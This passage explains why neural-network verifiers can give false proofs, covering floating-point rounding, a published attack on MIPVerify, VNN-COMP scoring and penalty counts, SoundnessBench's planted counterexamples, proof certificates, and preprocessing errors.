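The soundness proof for interval bounds assumes that the verifier calculates exactly, that its code has no errors, and that it analyses the same images and network that people will use. If any of these assumptions fails, the bounds may leave out an output that the network produces.

### Rounding

Computers store most numbers in floating point, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits. Single precision, the usual format for neural networks, keeps about seven, and double precision about sixteen. After each operation, the computer normally rounds the result to the nearest number it can store.

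Suppose a computer keeps three digits, and a unit multiplies a pixel in [0.401, 0.603] by 1.37. The exact output interval is [0.54937, 0.82611]. Rounding each limit to the nearest storable number gives [0.549, 0.826], which excludes 0.82611, the true output for a pixel value of 0.603. A verifier could then certify the false claim that the output never exceeds 0.826. Outward rounding avoids this by rounding lower limits down and upper limits up, which gives [0.549, 0.827] here.

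Outward rounding accounts for the verifier's own rounding errors, but the network also rounds when it runs. Suppose a unit adds 1,000, 4, 4 and 4 on the same three-digit computer. The exact sum is 1,012. A verifier that adds the three small numbers first gets 12, and outward rounding then gives the interval [1,010, 1,020]. A network that starts from 1,000 and adds the first 4 gets 1,004, which it rounds back to 1,000. The same happens with the other two 4s, so its output is 1,000, which is outside the interval. The interval correctly bounds the network as a mathematical function, but not the program that runs it. George and colleagues cite a 2025 paper in which Szász and colleagues argue more generally that soundness for a real-valued model does not automatically carry over to the deployed floating-point network.

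### Attacks that exploit rounding

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, used rounding errors to defeat MIPVerify, a complete verifier based on mixed-integer programs. They trained one small convolutional network on handwritten digits and one on CIFAR-10, and ran each with five different convolution programs. For each network, they took 32 pictures that MIPVerify had proved robust. Their attack has three steps:

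1. Dim the picture until the proof is about to fail, so that making it darker by a factor of about one ten-millionth would break the proof.
2. Find the image in the box around the dimmed picture where the correct class comes closest to losing.
3. Change small patches of that image at random by up to 0.0000002, keeping each change that lowers the margin.

In exact arithmetic, the changes in the last step would barely affect the margin, but they also change the rounding errors. The attack produced a wrong answer inside a "proved" box in 82 of 320 cases, 16 with digits and 66 with CIFAR-10. It worked best against Winograd convolution, a faster method with larger rounding errors, where it succeeded for 25 of the 32 CIFAR-10 pictures. In 18 cases, the network already misclassified the image produced by the second step.

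The attack moves each picture to the edge of what the verifier can prove, so the results are weak evidence of how often rounding invalidates a proof for an ordinary picture. They matter if an attacker can choose the picture.

Loose bounds give some protection against rounding errors. CROWN proved 29 of the 32 original digits robust but none of the dimmed ones, because its bounds were not tight enough for such close cases. Jia and Rinard also got a false proof from CROWN, but they had to design the network themselves. One of its two logits is always 0.0000001. The other comes from a ReLU whose input has a maximum of exactly 0 over the box, so in exact arithmetic that logit is always 0, below the first. CROWN therefore reported the network as robust. With each of the five convolution programs, they found an image in the box for which rounding errors raised the second logit above the first.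 A final layer can map the logits to ordinary values between −2 and 2, so such a network need not look suspicious. A company that accepts outside networks if they pass a verifier could be fooled this way.

### Bounds that allow for rounding

Jia and Rinard point out that proving slightly more than necessary, for example a radius of 0.1 when the claim is only 0.09999, does not guarantee that the claim is correct. The effect of rounding depends on the network, and the network's designer can magnify it.

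A verifier can instead calculate how large the rounding errors may be. If a unit adds n products in single precision, in any order, the error is at most about n × 0.00000006 times the sum of their absolute values. For 3,072 inputs, that is 0.018% of that sum. DeepZ and DeepPoly use rounding bounds of this general kind. These bounds cover networks that compute each sum of products directly, but not Winograd convolution or hardware with lower precision. Jia and Rinard therefore recommend stating which implementations a verifier's results hold for.

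PyRAT's developers describe it as sound for floating-point arithmetic on ordinary processors, but this claim does not cover the calculations it runs on graphics processors when splitting on larger ReLU networks. According to Kaulen and colleagues, PyRAT ran on a machine without a graphics processor in the 2025 competition. Its team chose a machine with one in 2026.

Exact arithmetic with fractions would remove the verifier's rounding errors, but it would probably be slow, and the result would hold only for a network that also runs in exact arithmetic. In 2020, Jia and Rinard knew of no deep-learning library that supported exact arithmetic.

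Another option is to restrict the numbers in the network. If every activation and every weight is a multiple of 0.01, each sum of products is a multiple of 0.0001. As long as the rounding error is below 0.00005, the program can round the result to the nearest multiple and recover the exact sum. The verifier and the network then agree perfectly. But the network has to be trained under this restriction, and researchers had studied that kind of training much less than ordinary training.

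### When is a counterexample valid?

Rounding also makes it hard to judge counterexamples. Earlier editions of VNN-COMP accepted counterexample images that exceeded the problem's limits by up to a small tolerance. Suppose a network is right for every pixel value up to 0.6, the limit of the box, and first fails at 0.60005. One tool could prove the property while another submitted 0.60005 as a counterexample, and both answers could count as correct.

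Ladner and colleagues describe a stricter rule for 2026. The submitted image must lie inside the box exactly. The organisers then run the network on it with a fixed version of ONNX Runtime, a standard program for running networks, and allow a tolerance of 0.0001 on the outputs only. If the property is that class A always beats class B, the rule works like this:

| Margin of A over B in the organisers' run | Verdict | Points | Refutes another tool's proof? |
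|---|---|---|---|
| −0.00003 | correct | 10 | yes |
| 0.00003 | correct within tolerance | 10 | no |
| 0.0003 | incorrect | −150 | no |

This rule cannot settle every borderline case because the organisers' run also rounds. If the exact margin is 0.0000001 but their run gives −0.0000001, the image counts as a counterexample, and a tool that correctly proved the property in exact arithmetic loses 150 points. If the exact margin is negative but their run gives a positive one, the run rejects a real counterexample and a false proof stands. Using the same software every time makes the verdict repeatable, but another program could give the opposite verdict.

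### Wrong answers in the competition

Ladner and colleagues count 1,135 penalised answers in the regular track of the 2026 competition. This total includes both false proofs and invalid or missing counterexamples, which the published counts do not separate. The table also includes the verifiers nnenum, from Stony Brook University, and CORA, from the Technical University of Munich.

| Tool | Penalised answers | Where they occurred |
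|---|---|---|
| Agate | 955 | 17 benchmarks, with 661 on sentence classifiers |
| NeuralSAT | 94 | 86 on sentence classifiers, 8 on SoundnessBench |
| nnenum | 58 | 54 on sentence classifiers, 4 elsewhere |
| SuperSimple | 14 | networks that encode logic formulas |
| ACT | 10 | 7 on shifted digits, 3 on ACAS Xu |
| SobolBox | 2 | cGAN |
| CORA | 1 | networks that encode logic formulas |
| Alpha-beta-CROWN | 1 | SoundnessBench |

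Most of Agate's penalties were probably for correct answers with faulty counterexamples. Its developer reports a last-minute error in the code that prepared counterexamples for submission. That would explain why Agate received almost as many penalties as there were properties that other tools found to be false (661 and 662 on the sentence classifiers, 46 and 47 on ACAS Xu).

The organisers penalised about 0.7% of the answers from the other twelve tools combined (180 penalties, against 24,126 accepted answers). Five tools, including Vibecheck and PyRAT, had no penalties.

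The count may also miss errors, because a false proof can earn full points if no tool produces a valid counterexample. This makes ACT's result on vision transformers hard to judge. ACT reported proofs for all 200 cases, while alpha-beta-CROWN, the next-best tool, left 77 undecided, so there may be up to 77 proofs that only ACT reported. No tool found a counterexample, but this is weak evidence that the proofs are correct, because the benchmark leaves out cases where PGD finds one. The proofs may be right, but a perfect score is surprising because ACT proved only 35 properties on CIFAR-100 images, compared with 127 for alpha-beta-CROWN.

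In 2023 the verifier Marabou reported proofs for every case in a vision-transformer benchmark, and no tool had found a counterexample. The proofs later turned out to be unsound because of problems with an external solver.

### Hidden counterexamples

To catch false proofs, testers need properties that they know to be false but that a verifier cannot easily refute. In *SoundnessBench*, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) create such properties by training networks to fail at chosen points. Their 26 networks are small two-class classifiers, and most take synthetic images of 5 by 5 pixels. For each network, they picked ten boxes and one image near the edge of each box, then trained the network to misclassify these images and to classify correctly the other points that PGD searched.

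The two aims conflict, so the training needed adjustments. The wrong class has to win by only 0.01, because a larger lead made the image easier to find. The training also reuses the altered images that PGD found in the last 300 rounds, because correcting the network on the newest ones often undid earlier corrections. PGD, with 1,000 restarts of 5,000 steps each, and AutoAttack, a collection of several attacks, both failed to find 206 of the 260 planted counterexamples. Each network also has ten boxes with no planted counterexample, so developers cannot assume that every property is false.

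Three of the four verifiers tested gave false proofs. On one network with average pooling, alpha-beta-CROWN "proved" all nine false properties when it split ReLUs and six of them when it split inputs. NeuralSAT also gave false proofs on this network. Both tools use the bounding library auto_LiRPA, which treated pooling windows as non-overlapping. This network's windows do overlap, so the library computed bounds for a different pooling operation. Its developers have since corrected the error. The case shows that agreement between two verifiers is weak evidence that a proof is correct if they share code.

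The 2023 version of Marabou wrongly reported 29 of 30 false properties as proved on one tanh network and two vision transformers. Its developers suspect the connection to an external solver, but the exact cause is unknown. PyRAT and the 2024 version of Marabou gave no false proofs, though neither could handle the transformers. A verifier can give no false proofs in a test and still be unsound, because it may have run out of time on the false properties.

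ACT checks sampled outputs against its own bounds. This needs no special networks, but it can miss large errors. For the unit from earlier that adds up 3,072 channel values, a million random images changed its output by at most about 5% of the largest possible change, so a bound 19 times too narrow could still contain every sampled output. The check can also miss errors in the splitting code, because a program that skips one part of the box may still compute correct bounds for the others.

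### Proofs that another program can check

A counterexample is easy to check, but accepting a proof normally means trusting the verifier. A proof certificate records enough of the argument for a simpler program to check the proof without repeating the search.

For the two-pixel network, the certificate could be the upper line from back-substitution, a₂ ≤ 0.5z₂ + 0.1. The checker confirms that z₂ lies in [−0.2, 0.2] and that the ReLU is not above the line at either end, then substitutes the line into the margin. For a proof by splitting, the certificate also lists the parts of the box, and the checker confirms that they cover all of it. An error in the gradient steps or the choice of splits can then produce a false proof only if the checker also has an error.

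Zhou and colleagues note that existing methods for producing such proofs each work only with a particular verifier, so they cannot be used to test most other tools. The competition still accepts proofs without certificates, but Ladner and colleagues describe requiring certificates as a longer-term goal.

TorchLean, the system by George and colleagues that writes the interval rules in Lean, can also check certificates from outside verifiers such as those in the CROWN family. It accepts a bound only if Lean can confirm it for the network as TorchLean defines it. Errors can also come from converting the network. Engineers usually build a network in one program, export it to a standard file, and load the file into a verifier that converts it again. Each step may change a detail, such as how a convolution treats the image border, or leave out a branch that the network did not take during export,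 so the proof may be valid only for a slightly different network. TorchLean avoids these conversions by using a shared network definition, which can use exact numbers, single precision or intervals.

The proof does not cover the code that runs TorchLean networks on graphics processors. Lean does not detect errors in this code or rounding that differs from the single-precision definition.

### The wrong images

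A verifier can also give a correct proof about the wrong set of images. Most verifiers let each channel value vary continuously, although stored images usually have whole-number values. Proofs still cover the whole-number images in the box, but a counterexample may have fractional values. Similarly, some images in a camera's box match no real view.

For example, suppose both pixels of the two-pixel network have grey level 51 (a brightness of 0.2). The lowest margin is then 0.1 − 6ε. With ε = 0.017 it is −0.002, so the box contains a counterexample. But this ε corresponds to 4.335 grey levels, and a stored pixel can only change by whole levels, so by at most 4. The lowest margin for those images is about 0.006, so the network classifies every stored image in the box correctly. Dividing grey levels by 255 also involves rounding, so the verifier has to round the limits of the box outward, or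 a pixel at its limit may fall just outside.

Errors in preprocessing, the steps between the stored picture and the network, can make a proof cover less than intended. George and colleagues list mismatched preprocessing among the common errors in machine-learning software. Many networks expect normalised values, such as (b − 0.5)/0.25 for a brightness b. A change of 8 grey levels is about 0.031 in brightness but 0.125 after normalisation. If someone uses 0.031 as the radius for the normalised values, the verifier's proof will be correct but will cover changes of only 2 grey levels, a quarter of the intended range.

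Resizing can cause a similar error. Bicubic resizing, a common method, gives some neighbouring pixels negative weights. One version uses the weights −1/16, 9/16, 9/16 and −1/16 along each row and column for a point halfway between pixels. Their absolute values add up to 1.25 in one dimension and about 1.56 in two. If each original pixel may change by up to 8 grey levels, a resized pixel can change by up to 12.5, so a box of 8 levels around the resized picture misses some possible images. Normalisation and bicubic resizing are both affine, so engineers can add them to the network as layers and place the box around the original picture. JPEG compression is harder to include because it rounds values to coarse steps, so a tiny change in the picture can move a rounded value by a whole step.
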